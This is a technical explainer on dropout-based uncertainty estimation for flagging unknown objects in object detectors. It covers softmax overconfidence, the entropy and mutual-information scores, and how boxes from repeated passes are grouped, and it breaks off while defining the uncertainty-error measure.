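# Uncertainty estimation for flagging unknown objects in open-set visual recognition

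## How object detectors go wrong on unknown objects

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class name and a score between 0 and 1. Driver-assistance systems, mobile robots and surveillance cameras depend on these lists. Developers choose a fixed set of classes before training, and the detector learns them from photographs in which people have drawn boxes around objects of those classes. Two public collections of such photographs, Pascal VOC and the larger COCO, cover 20 and 80 classes respectively. In *Towards Open World Object Detection*, Joseph, Khan and colleagues (2021) contrast these figures with the unlimited number of classes in the real world. A detector in use will eventually encounter an object that belongs to none of the classes it has learned.

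In *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, Dhamija, Günther and colleagues trained two standard detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, on the 20 VOC classes, which include cow, horse and sheep but not elephant. They then ran both on pictures of elephants. Faster R-CNN detected a cow with a score of 0.96, and RetinaNet detected a cow with a score of 0.77.

A user who sees a score of 0.96 has no reason to suspect an error. Researchers have therefore looked for a separate estimate of uncertainty that would be high for the elephant and low for a real cow. One way to get such an estimate is dropout sampling, which repeats the run with random parts of the network switched off. How well any such estimate can work depends on how the detector produces its boxes.

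### From image to labelled boxes

Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain an object, then classifies each region and adjusts its edges. RetinaNet and the YOLO family skip the proposals and predict classes and boxes densely across the whole image. Both kinds of detector compute a raw number, called a logit, for each class in each region, and a fixed function turns the logits into scores.

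Faster R-CNN converts logits to scores with the softmax, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum over all classes, including an extra "background" class for regions without an object of interest. If there are only three classes and the elephant produces logits of 5 for cow, 2 for horse and 1 for background, the softmax gives scores of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Subtracting 4 from every logit, which gives 1, −2 and −3, leaves these scores unchanged. The cow score therefore depends on how far the cow logit is above the others, not on how cow-like the region is in absolute terms. For the detector to label an elephant as a cow with high confidence, the elephant only has to resemble a cow much more than it resembles a bus or a patch of grass.

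RetinaNet applies a sigmoid to each logit separately; a logit of about 1.2 gives the 0.77 above. All the class scores can therefore be low at once, as they should be for an elephant, but in practice they often aren't. Training sets the border between cow and not-cow near the training examples but doesn't limit how far the cow side extends beyond them, and Dhamija and colleagues point out that unknown objects often fall there with high scores. The YOLO detectors they examined add an "objectness" score, meant as the probability that a region holds some known object, but this score was also high for many unknown objects.

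A detector usually predicts many overlapping boxes for a single object. Most detectors remove the extras with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the highest-scoring box left. A variant, Soft-NMS, lowers the scores of the overlapping boxes instead of deleting them. Standard non-maximum suppression treats each class separately, so a cow box does not remove a horse box, and both can remain in the output for one unknown animal. *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which Faster R-CNN, which had not learned the sheep class, labeled sheep as cows and horses with scores of 98%, 93% and 90%.

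Some newer detectors do without this step. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) train part of the network to produce a single box per object, though they note that most detectors built on convolutional networks still need suppression. The elephant would still be labelled a cow, but with one box instead of several.

In the last step, the detector discards every box whose class score falls below a confidence threshold. According to Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, developers usually choose the threshold that gives the best accuracy on the known classes, without considering unknown objects.

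### Labelled, ignored or flagged

The detector may label the elephant as a known class, which is an open-set error. It may ignore the elephant because no class score reached the confidence threshold. Or the system may flag the elephant as unknown, which requires either an explicit unknown class or a test that computes an uncertainty value for each box and rejects the box when the value exceeds a rejection threshold. A standard detector has neither.

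An uncertainty test can act only on boxes that the detector has already produced, so even a perfect test will miss an unknown object that has no box. This happens often. Montoya and colleagues ran Faster R-CNN on a common benchmark for unknown objects and counted the images without a single box above the confidence threshold. These made up 27% and 36% of the images from the benchmark's two sources for a detector trained on VOC, and 59% and 45% for one trained on BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes. In the worst case, the results that earlier papers had reported for their uncertainty scores on this benchmark were therefore based on about 40% of the images.

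Whether a detector fails when it ignores an unknown object, such as an elephant, depends on the application. Software that counts cows in aerial photographs should ignore the elephant, because a detector is meant to ignore objects outside its classes. But a car that has to stop for the elephant needs to detect it. Lowering the confidence threshold would send more boxes to the uncertainty test, but many of the extra boxes would be clutter, which the test would also have to filter out.

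More than one of these outcomes can also occur on a single object. In *Beyond Proposals*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that detectors with an unknown class can give contradictory labels to neighbouring boxes on the same object, confidently labelling some as known and others as unknown. Non-maximum suppression does not reliably resolve these conflicts.

### Why a background class is not enough

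Detectors already have a place for objects outside the list, such as the background class in Faster R-CNN, but they often fail to put the elephant there. Dividing object classes by what appeared in the training data helps explain why.

Known classes have labels in the training data. Known unknowns are things the detector has learned to ignore, such as the grass, trees and sky around labelled animals. Unknown unknowns never appeared in training. Dhamija and colleagues add a category specific to detection, the mixed unknown, because a photograph, unlike a crop of a single object, can contain both known and unknown objects. *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) points out that, as a result, objects of "unknown" classes also appear in the training images, but without labels. Ammar, Kiselov and colleagues confirm this in *Open-set object detection* (2024)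 for the usual pairing of datasets, in which a detector is trained on the 20 VOC classes and then tested on the 60 other classes in COCO. Many of the VOC training photographs contain objects from those 60 classes.

A laptop on a dining table in a VOC photograph has no box around it, so training pushes the network to treat it as background. This helps the network ignore laptops, but not elephants if the training photographs contain none. The background class is learned from a finite sample of an unlimited set, and Dhamija and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect the rejection of objects that were never in the sample. An elephant standing in a field shares legs, hide and surroundings with the cows in the training set, but mostly just grass with the background examples.

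The background score also cannot be used afterward to reject an unknown object that the detector has confidently labeled as a known class. Softmax scores add up to 1, so a region that scores 0.96 for cow can score at most 0.04 for background. When the detector does assign an unknown object to the background class, it ignores the object instead of flagging it.

The distinction between seen and unseen objects also affects how errors are counted. Broadly defined, an unknown object is any object whose class had no label in training, even if it appeared in the background of a training image. Miller and colleagues (2021) use a stricter definition. They removed every training image that contained a held-out class, so every open-set error in their experiments involves a class absent from the training images. They count a box on an unlabelled background object as a closed-set error. Open-set error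 counts under the two definitions therefore measure slightly different things.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A detector can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, which more data of the right kind would reduce. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) illustrates epistemic uncertainty with a model trained on one cat and a hundred dogs, which does badly on cats until it is trained on more of them.

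Street scenes show both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, trained a network to assign a class to every pixel. Its aleatoric uncertainty rose along the outlines of objects. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, explains that annotators mislabel pixels where pavement meets road, and that more photographs would not make the border clearer. In another scene, the network failed to recognise a footpath, and its epistemic uncertainty was high there but its aleatoric uncertainty was not, probably because the training images contained no pavement quite like it.

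In the running example, a distant speck that might be a cow or a horse presents aleatoric uncertainty. The uncertainty about the elephant in plain view is epistemic, and training on a few hundred labelled images of elephants would resolve it. Epistemic uncertainty is therefore the one to measure for open-set errors, but a single set of class scores does not isolate it. Scores of 0.5 for cow and 0.5 for horse could come from the speck or from an unfamiliar animal close by, and a score of 0.96 for cow could come from a cow or an elephant.

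### Neighbouring tasks with similar names

Work on this problem goes by several names, which papers do not always distinguish. In open-set recognition, a classifier must sort whole images of known classes correctly and reject images of any other class. Out-of-distribution detection means deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data, which in most work means deciding whether its class is new. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, regard these two as largely the same problem tested differently: researchers on open-set recognition usually split the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, while those on out-of-distribution detection use other datasets for the unknown inputs. In open-set object detection, a detector must draw boxes around both known and unknown objects without assigning the unknown ones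 to known classes. In open-world object detection, which Joseph and colleagues introduced, the detector must also learn new classes once people label some of the flagged objects, without forgetting the old ones.

Out-of-distribution detection methods adapted to object detectors re-sort the boxes the detector has already produced and don't try to find objects it missed. Dropout sampling does the same, although it was introduced as open-set detection.

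The goal of finding every unknown object is also not well defined. Hosoya and colleagues (2022) observe in *Rethinking Open-Set Object Detection* that if unknown classes can be anything, the detector has to find every "object" in the picture, and there is no agreed definition of what counts as one. For example, it is unclear whether a tree is an object or background, or whether a shirt is a separate object from the person wearing it. An uncertainty test on the detector's existing boxes mostly avoids these questions, but it can't find objects the detector didn't box.

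### Measuring success and error

To score a detector, evaluators first decide whether each predicted box is on an object. They use intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted box and the object's labeled box divided by the total area the two cover. If both boxes are 100 by 100 pixels and one is shifted sideways by 20, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. With a shift of 50, the IoU is 0.33. A predicted box usually counts as on the object if the IoU is at least 0.5.

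Suppose a test set contains 160 objects of known classes and 40 elephants, an unknown class, and the detector returns 100 detections. Eighty are correct, 12 are elephants labelled as cows, and 8 are other mistakes. Precision, the share of detections that are correct, is 80/100 = 0.80. Recall, the share of known objects found, is 80/160 = 0.50. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.62 here. The 12 mislabelled elephants are open-set errors, and *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (Miller, Nicholson and colleagues, 2017) calls their count the absolute open-set error. The detector returned no box for the other 28 elephants, and none of these four figures reflects them, though other measures, such as unknown recall, do.

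If an uncertainty test then rejects 10 of the 12 elephants and, by mistake, 10 of the correct detections, open-set errors fall from 12 to 2 and precision rises to 0.88. But recall falls to 0.44 and F1 to 0.58. The detector is now worse by F1, although someone whose robot must not mistake elephants for cows would readily use the test.

All of these figures depend on the chosen thresholds. Mean average precision (mAP), the standard score for known classes, removes some of that dependence. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the score cut-off varies, averaged over classes. If the area is 0.9 for cow and 0.5 for horse, mAP is 0.7, which papers often print as 70. The versions of YOLO26 reach 40.9 to 57.5 on COCO, where mAP is by convention also averaged over several IoU requirements, most of them stricter than 0.5. On an ordinary test set, mAP does not distinguish false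 detections on unknown objects from those on random texture, so a high value is weak evidence about how a detector handles unknown objects such as elephants. Miller and colleagues measured an mAP of 74.1 for a VOC-trained Faster R-CNN on test images without held-out classes. The detector scored 53.9 when the images included those classes and the rejection threshold still let through a fifth of the open-set errors.

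AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen unknown or wrong detection gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. If two correct detections have uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.4 and two errors have 0.3 and 0.9, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.75; guessing would give 0.5. Even with a high AUROC, rejecting most errors can mean rejecting many correct detections too. In the 2021 experiments of Miller and colleagues, the entropy (spread) of an unmodified Faster R-CNN's class scores reached an AUROC of 0.874 on VOC classes, but the threshold that limited acceptance of open-set errors to 5% kept only 48.7% of the correct detections.

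## Dropout sampling and the uncertainty scores computed from it

Networks normally use dropout only during training. Dropout sampling leaves it on afterward, runs the same image through the network several times and measures how much the class scores vary. The justification comes from Bayesian statistics, which treats a network's weights as uncertain quantities instead of fixed numbers.

### Dropout as a training method

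A layer of a neural network multiplies each incoming value by a learned weight and adds up the products. During training, dropout sets a random selection of the incoming values to zero, with a new selection for each image. The drop rate is the chance that a given value becomes zero. Since any value may be missing, the network has to use many of them to recognize a class, which makes it less likely to fit accidental details of the training images.

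Suppose the values 2, 1 and 3 enter the last layer of a detector, and its weights for the class "cow" are 1, 2 and 1. The cow logit is then 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. At a drop rate of 0.5, one random mask might remove the second value and leave 2 + 3 = 5. The network doubles this to 10 because dropout removes half of the values on average. Another mask might keep only the second value and leave 2, which is doubled to 4. The average over all eight possible masks is 7, the same as the logit with dropout off.

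In standard use, the cow logit for this image is therefore always 7. With dropout left on, it is 10 in one pass and 4 in another, so the softmax scores also change.

### From random masks to a distribution over weights

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that this variation approximates the predictions of a network whose weights follow a probability distribution. Their proof uses deep Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions, but they note that the result also holds for neural networks with uncertain weights. Work on detectors generally uses the neural network version.

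The argument starts with a prior p(w), a distribution over the weights w chosen before training, usually a bell curve around zero. Bayes' rule combines it with the training data D to give the posterior:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

Weights that give the training labels a high probability gain in the posterior. Many different settings may do about equally well on cows and horses without agreeing about elephants. The Bayesian prediction for a new image x averages over all of them, each counted according to its posterior probability:

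p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

An ordinary network uses a single setting of the weights in place of this average.

The posterior is out of reach because p(D) is itself an integral over every possible setting of what may be millions of weights. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(w) and adjusts q to bring the two as close together as possible. Gal and Ghahramani build q from dropout masks. Each layer has a learned matrix A, and a random draw of its weights is

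W = A · diag(z)

where z is a list of zeros and ones, and each entry is 1 with probability k, the share of values that dropout keeps. A zero in z blanks out one column of A, which has the same effect as removing the value that the column multiplies. Drawing weights from q therefore amounts to running the network with dropout on. A layer with 1,000 inputs has 2^1000 possible masks, but they all share the same matrix A, so training only has to adjust A.

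The usual measure of the difference between q and the posterior is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Computing it directly would require the unknown posterior, but an identity gets around this:

ln p(D) = KL(q(w) ‖ p(w | D)) + ELBO

ELBO = average over q of ln p(D | w) − KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

The evidence lower bound (ELBO) contains the prior instead of the posterior. Since ln p(D) does not depend on q, any change to q that raises the ELBO lowers q's divergence from the posterior by the same amount.

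Both terms of the ELBO correspond to parts of ordinary training. The first is high when the network predicts the training labels well under random masks. If training draws one mask per image, maximising this term means minimising the usual classification loss with dropout on. The second term keeps q close to the prior. For a bell-curve prior, Gal and Ghahramani approximate it by (k l² / 2) times the sum of the squared entries of A, where a larger l means a narrower prior. This has the form of weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is already part of most training. A network trained with dropout and weight decay has therefore already fitted q and does not need retraining.

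For prediction, q takes the place of the posterior, and an average over T random masks takes the place of the integral:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/T) Σₜ p(y | x, wₜ)

Each term in the sum is the output of one forward pass with dropout on.

### Exact and approximate steps

The identity for ln p(D) is exact, as is the equivalence between removing a value and setting a column to zero. Using one mask per training image gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the first ELBO term.

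The weight-decay step is weaker. The masks put all of q's probability on separate points, but a bell curve gives any single point zero probability, so the KL divergence between q and the bell curve is infinite. In their appendix, Gal and Ghahramani replace each point with a very narrow bell curve of width σ. Their formula for the penalty then holds approximately if the layer has many units and σ is small. The divergence still grows without limit as σ approaches zero, so they fix σ at the rounding precision of the computer's arithmetic, about 10^−33 in their example. The growing term then becomes a large constant, which doesn't affect training.

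Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026), in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, extend the argument from single units to whole blocks of layers and run into the same difficulty. They call the divergence between a discrete distribution and a continuous prior ill-posed and describe ordinary training with weight decay as a practical substitute for maximising the ELBO.

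The choice of q is a larger approximation. Training finds a good distribution among those that masks can produce, but Valdenegro-Toro notes that the quality of the approximation remains unknown. Every draw from q is the same matrix with some columns set to zero. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) concludes that the draws stay in a narrow region around one solution and tend to understate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data.

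The final average is also approximate, because the number of passes, T, is finite. Increasing T brings the average closer to the exact average over q but does not reduce the difference between q and the posterior.

### Entropy, mutual information and variance

Each pass t gives a score sₜ(c) for every class c, and the mean score over T passes is

m(c) = (1/T) Σₜ sₜ(c)

Predictive entropy measures how evenly the mean scores are spread over the classes:

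H(m) = −Σ m(c) ln m(c), summed over classes

The entropy of the mean scores is zero if one class has a mean score of 1, and it is highest if all classes have the same mean score. The maximum is the logarithm of the number of classes. For 20 classes, this is about 3.0 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the single passes:

MI = H(m) − (1/T) Σₜ H(sₜ)

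Mutual information is the entropy of the averaged scores minus the average entropy of the individual passes, so it is zero when all passes give the same scores. The average entropy estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and mutual information estimates epistemic uncertainty.

The variance of a class score measures the same spread more directly:

V(c) = (1/T) Σₜ (sₜ(c) − m(c))²

To get a single number per detection, one can average V(c) over the classes or take its value for the winning class.

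The table applies all three to a detector with only two classes, cow and horse.

| Scores for (cow, horse) | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Variance of the cow score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.01) in every pass | 0.056 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) in every pass | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) in turn | 0.693 | 0.637 | 0.240 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) in turn | 0.562 | 0.063 | 0.023 |

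The second and third rows have the same mean scores, (0.5, 0.5), and so the same predictive entropy of 0.693 nats. In the second row, each pass also has an entropy of 0.693, so subtracting it leaves a mutual information of zero. In the third row, each pass is nearly certain, with an entropy of 0.056, so the mutual information is about 0.637.

The second row shows the scores we would expect for the distant speck that might be a cow or a horse. If the training data included many such specks, half labelled cow and half labelled horse, the best possible scores would be (0.5, 0.5) under every mask.

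The third row shows the pattern expected from an unknown object. Training penalised wrong answers on cows and horses under all the masks it drew, so the masked networks should mostly agree on those classes. Elephants had no training label, so the networks were never trained to agree on them. One mask may leave mainly the features for hide and legs, which favour cow, while another leaves features that favour horse.

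This disagreement is not guaranteed, however. If every mask gives the elephant a cow score of 0.99, as in the first row of the table, none of the three scores can separate it from a real cow. If every pass instead gives (0.5, 0.5), predictive entropy would flag the elephant but mutual information would not. Predictive entropy would also flag the ambiguous speck, which may be acceptable because there may be good reason for a robot not to rely on either detection. Telling the elephant from the speck matters more when choosing images for people to label, because labelling more ambiguous specks does little to improve the network.

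In the fourth row, the passes all favor cow but give it different scores. Most of the entropy comes from the individual passes, and mutual information is only 0.063. When scores vary this little between passes, mutual information is approximately half the sum of V(c)/m(c) over the classes, which is 0.060 here. Because V(c) is divided by m(c), the same variance adds more to the sum in a class with a low mean score.

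Gal and Ghahramani showed a pattern like the third row in a network that classifies handwritten digits. They ran 100 passes on each of twelve images of a 1 at successive rotations. The predicted digit was 1 for the first five images, 5 for the next two and 7 for the last five. Near the change from 1 to 5, a single pass could give the digit 5 a score close to 1, but its scores over the 100 passes covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1. A rotated 1 still belongs to a known class, so the experiment shows sensitivity to an unfamiliar view but doesn't test an unfamiliar kind of object.

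Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as either kind depending on the model and its inputs. They also cite work showing that mutual information can underestimate epistemic uncertainty when there are many classes.

Gal and Ghahramani point out that dropout uncertainty is not calibrated and that its scale can differ between models and datasets. In their example, a standard deviation of 5 is extreme for a model whose other outputs range from 0.2 to 2, but unusually low for a model whose outputs range from 10 to 15. A rejection threshold tuned on one detector therefore can't simply be reused on another.

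#### Details of the calculation

The formulas assume softmax scores, which add up to 1. Detectors with a separate sigmoid for each class need a different entropy. For these, Müller and colleagues treat each class as a yes-or-no question, calculate the entropy of each mean score and average over the classes. When there are many classes, uncertainty about one of them has little effect on the average. With 80 classes that all score 0.01, the average is 0.056 nats. If the cow score rises to 0.5, the most uncertain value, the average rises only to 0.064.

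Müller and colleagues tested their detectors on drawings, tattoos and other unusual depictions of known classes. Faster R-CNN's entropy was nearly twice as high on tattoos as on ordinary photographs, but entropy barely changed for two detectors with sigmoid scores. Müller and colleagues attribute the small change to overconfidence, though the averaging may account for part of it.

It also matters whether the scores or the logits are averaged. If the cow score is 0.99 in one pass and 0.60 in another, the mean score is about 0.80. Averaging the logits and then converting the mean to a score gives 0.92, so the same two passes look more certain.

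### Where to put dropout, and how much

In Gal and Ghahramani's theory, dropout comes before every layer that has weights. A layer without dropout keeps one fixed set of weights, so the scores don't reflect uncertainty about them. Image networks traditionally have dropout only near the end, because standard dropout after convolutions had reduced accuracy on some networks in tests. Gal and Ghahramani reported much better results on some networks when they placed dropout before every layer with weights and sampled masks at test time.

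Miller and colleagues used SSD, a detector that predicts boxes without a separate proposal stage, in their 2017 experiments. Its base network follows the traditional design, with 13 convolutional layers, then three fully connected layers, and dropout only after the first two fully connected layers. The convolutional features are therefore identical in every pass. If the convolutional layers produce almost the same features for elephant hide as for cow hide, dropout can vary only how later layers process those features. Gillis and Trappenberg report that dropout in the last layer alone clearly improves on a single softmax score, but gives only part of the benefit of dropout throughout the network.

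Dropout sampling can use an existing network unchanged only if that network was trained with dropout. Many current detectors have no suitable dropout layers and need them added. Müller and colleagues added dropout to pretrained versions of Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx, a transformer-based detector. They then trained Faster R-CNN for 12 more epochs (passes through the training set) and the other two for 20. With only minimal further training, the detectors were so fragile that drop rates had to stay near 0.01.

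The best position for dropout depended on the detector. Müller and colleagues ranked detections by entropy, removed the most uncertain ones in steps and averaged the precision of the remaining detections across those steps. Using dropout only in the last candidate layer of YOLOv8x, rather than only in the first, raised this average from 0.725 to 0.824. The same change raised it from 0.822 to 0.894 for RT-DETRx but lowered it slightly for Faster R-CNN, from 0.680 to 0.672. However, YOLOv8x's confidence matched its accuracy slightly better with dropout in the first layer. These tests used COCO images and known classes, so they don't show which position is best for unknown objects.

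The drop rate determines both how strongly dropout regularizes the network during training and how much the passes differ afterwards. Gal and Ghahramani used 0.5 before the last layer of the digit network, and as little as 0.005 in very small networks with 50 units. In the Faster R-CNN tests of Müller and colleagues, rates near 0.1 gave the highest mAP, while rates near 0.3 lowered it considerably without a matching gain in the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

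Sources differ on how much the drop rate affects the uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg list sensitivity to the rate among the method's main weaknesses. Gal and Ghahramani found that rates of 0.1 and 0.2 led to almost the same uncertainty once training had converged, because the learned weights had adjusted. But their comparison used a small network and about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. A detector adapted with a short round of extra training may be much further from convergence, so it seems safer to tune the rate. Some later methods learn it during training.

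### How many passes

The mean score from T passes has a standard error equal to the standard deviation of the single-pass scores divided by √T, so halving the error takes four times as many passes. In the fourth row of the table, the standard deviation is 0.15, so random passes of that kind would give a standard error of 0.047 after 10 passes and 0.024 after 40. The estimate is noisiest for the detections on which the passes disagree most. In the third row, the standard deviation is 0.49, and the standard error would still be 0.15 after 10 passes.

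Mutual information is also too low on average with few passes, and with a single pass it is always zero. If each pass gives (0.99, 0.01) or (0.01, 0.99) at random, two passes agree half the time, and the expected value is 0.32 instead of 0.637. With 10 passes it is 0.59. A rejection threshold tuned with 10 passes may therefore need adjusting for 40.

Published studies use widely different numbers of passes. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 to draw smooth plots but found 10 enough for a reasonable estimate. Miller and colleagues compared 10, 20, 30 and 42. In object detection, extra passes reduce sampling error and may also produce boxes on objects that the other passes missed. Müller and colleagues tried between 5 and 20 passes and found that the number mattered little compared with the confidence threshold.

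Repeated passes can take a lot of time and computation for a robot or a car. One pass took 0.05 seconds in Miller and colleagues' system, so 20 passes in sequence take one second. Gal and Ghahramani note that passes can run in parallel, which saves time but not computation.

Miller and colleagues suggest reducing computation by running the layers before the first dropout layer once, storing the result and repeating only the rest. This works because those early layers give the same result in every pass. If 90% of the computation comes before the first dropout layer, 20 passes take as much computation as 0.9 + 20 × 0.1 = 2.9 ordinary ones. If dropout starts in the first layer, there is nothing to reuse. Starting dropout later therefore reduces computation more, but it also leaves more weights fixed.

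### Other ways to get varied predictions

The three scores need only a set of predictions for the same object, and dropout is one of several ways to produce that set. DropConnect removes individual weights instead of the values that enter a layer. Stochastic depth, which Müller and colleagues study, skips whole blocks of layers.

DropBlock removes a connected patch of a feature map, the grid of values that a convolutional layer produces. This is a harsher change than ordinary dropout, which removes single values and loses little information because neighbouring values tend to carry similar information. In tests by Müller and colleagues, DropBlock severely damaged YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx when placed anywhere except in the last layer of the backbone, the part of the network that extracts features. They suggest it may work better closer to the detection outputs, where earlier researchers had used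 it successfully.

Batch-normalisation sampling can be used on networks trained without dropout, because its randomness comes from batch normalisation, which many image networks already have. During training, batch normalisation rescales each feature by its mean and variance over a small random batch of images, so the result for one image depends on the others in its batch. After training, the network normally uses fixed averages of these means and variances. Batch-normalisation sampling instead draws a new mean and variance for each pass, similar to those of a random training batch.

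A deep ensemble uses several networks instead of random masks. The networks have the same architecture and are trained on the same data, but each starts from different random weights. The ensemble averages its members' class scores, and the formulas for entropy, mutual information and variance stay the same, with networks in place of passes. Five members are typical, and Gillis and Trappenberg report diminishing returns beyond that.

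The members of an ensemble usually end up with quite different weights that fit the training data about equally well. Weights between these solutions fit much worse, so training rarely moves from one solution to another. Dropout passes use masked versions of a single network, which stay close to one solution and are highly correlated. Two separately trained networks are therefore more likely to disagree about an unknown object, such as an elephant, than two dropout passes are.

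Gillis and Trappenberg describe deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard for uncertainty estimation, outperforming dropout sampling in several independent benchmarks. They add that the lead narrows once each member's confidence is corrected to match its accuracy, and that methods that need less computation may recover much of the benefit.

An ensemble of five takes five times the training and memory of a single network. At test time it needs five full passes, whereas a dropout detector might need 20 unless it can reuse the output of its early layers. Ensembles that share most of their weights need fewer resources, but sharing tends to make the members alike. In BatchEnsemble, where each member applies a small adjustment to common weights, the members made nearly identical predictions, and the ensemble was poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

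## Grouping boxes from repeated passes into objects

Averaging over passes is simple for an image classifier, because each forward pass returns one list of class scores for the whole image. A detector returns a list of boxes, and with dropout on, the list changes from pass to pass. One pass may return a cow and a horse, the next may return both with their box edges shifted by a few pixels, and a third may return only the horse. The output doesn't link boxes across passes, so software has to match them before it can average their scores, and matching errors distort the uncertainty estimate.

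### The first grouping algorithm

Miller and colleagues used a simple procedure when they introduced dropout sampling for detection in 2017:

1. Run the image through the detector several times with dropout on. Each pass returns detections, each with four box coordinates and a list of softmax scores.
2. Pool the detections from all passes.
3. Join detections whose boxes have an IoU of at least 0.95. Each resulting group is an observation.
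4. Average the scores and the box coordinates within each observation.
5. Compute the entropy of the average scores, and reject the observation if the entropy exceeds the rejection threshold.

In one of their images, a single SSD pass gave 9 detections and 42 dropout passes gave 393, which the algorithm grouped into 29 observations of about 14 detections each. An object detected in every pass and grouped perfectly would have 42.

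An IoU threshold of 0.95 is strict. A box 200 pixels wide can move sideways by 5 pixels and still meet it, but a box 20 pixels wide fails after moving by one. The boxes on a small object are therefore especially likely to be split into several observations. Miller and colleagues also tried lower thresholds such as 0.8, which often grouped boxes on different objects in cluttered scenes. They preferred several observations per object, because later processing can fuse two observations more easily than it can separate a mixed one.

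Miller and colleagues define an observation as a set of boxes in which every pair has an IoU of at least 0.95, but they build it with union-find, a data structure that merges two sets as soon as any of their members are linked. This leaves it unclear whether every pair in a group must meet the threshold. If three boxes 200 pixels wide each sit 4 pixels to the right of the last, neighbours have an IoU of 0.96 and the outer two only 0.92. Plain union-find would group all three even though the outer pair falls below the threshold.

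### How a wrong merge creates uncertainty

Suppose a horse stands almost directly behind a cow, and a detector with only these two classes finds both animals in each of three passes. All the boxes are 200 pixels wide and the same height, and differ only in horizontal position.

| Pass | Cow box: left edge | Cow box: scores (cow, horse) | Horse box: left edge | Horse box: scores (cow, horse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
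| 1 | 0 | (0.98, 0.02) | 22 | (0.04, 0.96) |
| 2 | 2 | (0.96, 0.04) | 20 | (0.02, 0.98) |
| 3 | 4 | (0.97, 0.03) | 18 | (0.03, 0.97) |

The three cow boxes overlap one another with an IoU of at least 0.96, as do the three horse boxes. The IoU between a cow box and a horse box ranges from 0.80 to 0.87. A threshold of 0.95 therefore groups the boxes into two observations, with mean scores of (0.97, 0.03) and (0.03, 0.97) and an entropy of 0.135 nats each.

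A threshold of 0.8 puts all six boxes into one observation. The mean scores become (0.5, 0.5), and the entropy rises to 0.693, the maximum for two classes. Mutual information rises from 0.001 to 0.56. We would expect this kind of disagreement from an unknown object, but every pass identified both animals correctly. With a rejection threshold of 0.5, the system would discard two correct detections.

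Splitting boxes that belong together lowers the measured uncertainty. For example, an elephant might get cow and horse scores of (0.99, 0.01) in half the passes and (0.01, 0.99) in the other half. Grouped together, these boxes have an entropy of 0.693. If the software separates them into a cow observation and a horse observation, each has an entropy of only 0.056 and a mutual information of zero, so the elephant passes the uncertainty test twice, as a cow and as a horse.

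### A comparison of grouping rules

In *Evaluating Merging Strategies for Sampling-based Uncertainty Techniques in Object Detection*, Miller, Dayoub and colleagues (2018) tested how much the grouping rule matters. They trained SSD on VOC, fine-tuned it with dropout on the last two layers of its base network at a drop rate of 0.5, and ran 20 passes per image. They grouped the resulting boxes in 36 ways, combining similarity measures with clustering methods.

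Their spatial measures were IoU and two cost functions from object tracking that compare the position and shape of boxes. They also compared classes in two ways. The same-label rule groups two detections only if they have the same highest-scoring class, while KL divergence compares their full lists of class scores.

The four clustering methods work as follows:

- Sequential clustering takes the detections one at a time. Each joins the most similar existing group if the similarity reaches a threshold, and otherwise starts a new group. The IoU thresholds were 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95.
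- Exclusive sequential clustering adds the condition that a group may hold only one box from each pass.
- The Hungarian method starts with the boxes from the first pass as groups, then assigns the boxes of each later pass to groups so that the total cost is as low as possible. It also allows only one box per pass in a group, but has no similarity threshold.
- HDBSCAN looks for places where many points lie close together and treats isolated points as noise. It received only two numbers per box, such as the coordinates of its centre, and no class information.

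Miller and colleagues tested the detector on the 4,952 images of the VOC 2007 test set for known classes, 918 COCO images without any VOC class for near unknowns, and 2,899 underwater images for far unknowns. "Near" and "far" describe whole scenes as well as objects, so the unusual surroundings may have caused some of the detector's uncertainty underwater.

#### Uncertainty error and precision–recall measures

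The main measure of uncertainty was the uncertainty error. For a rejection threshold δ, it is

UE(δ) = ½ × (share of correct detections with uncertainty above δ) + ½ × (share of incorrect detections with uncertainty of δ or less)

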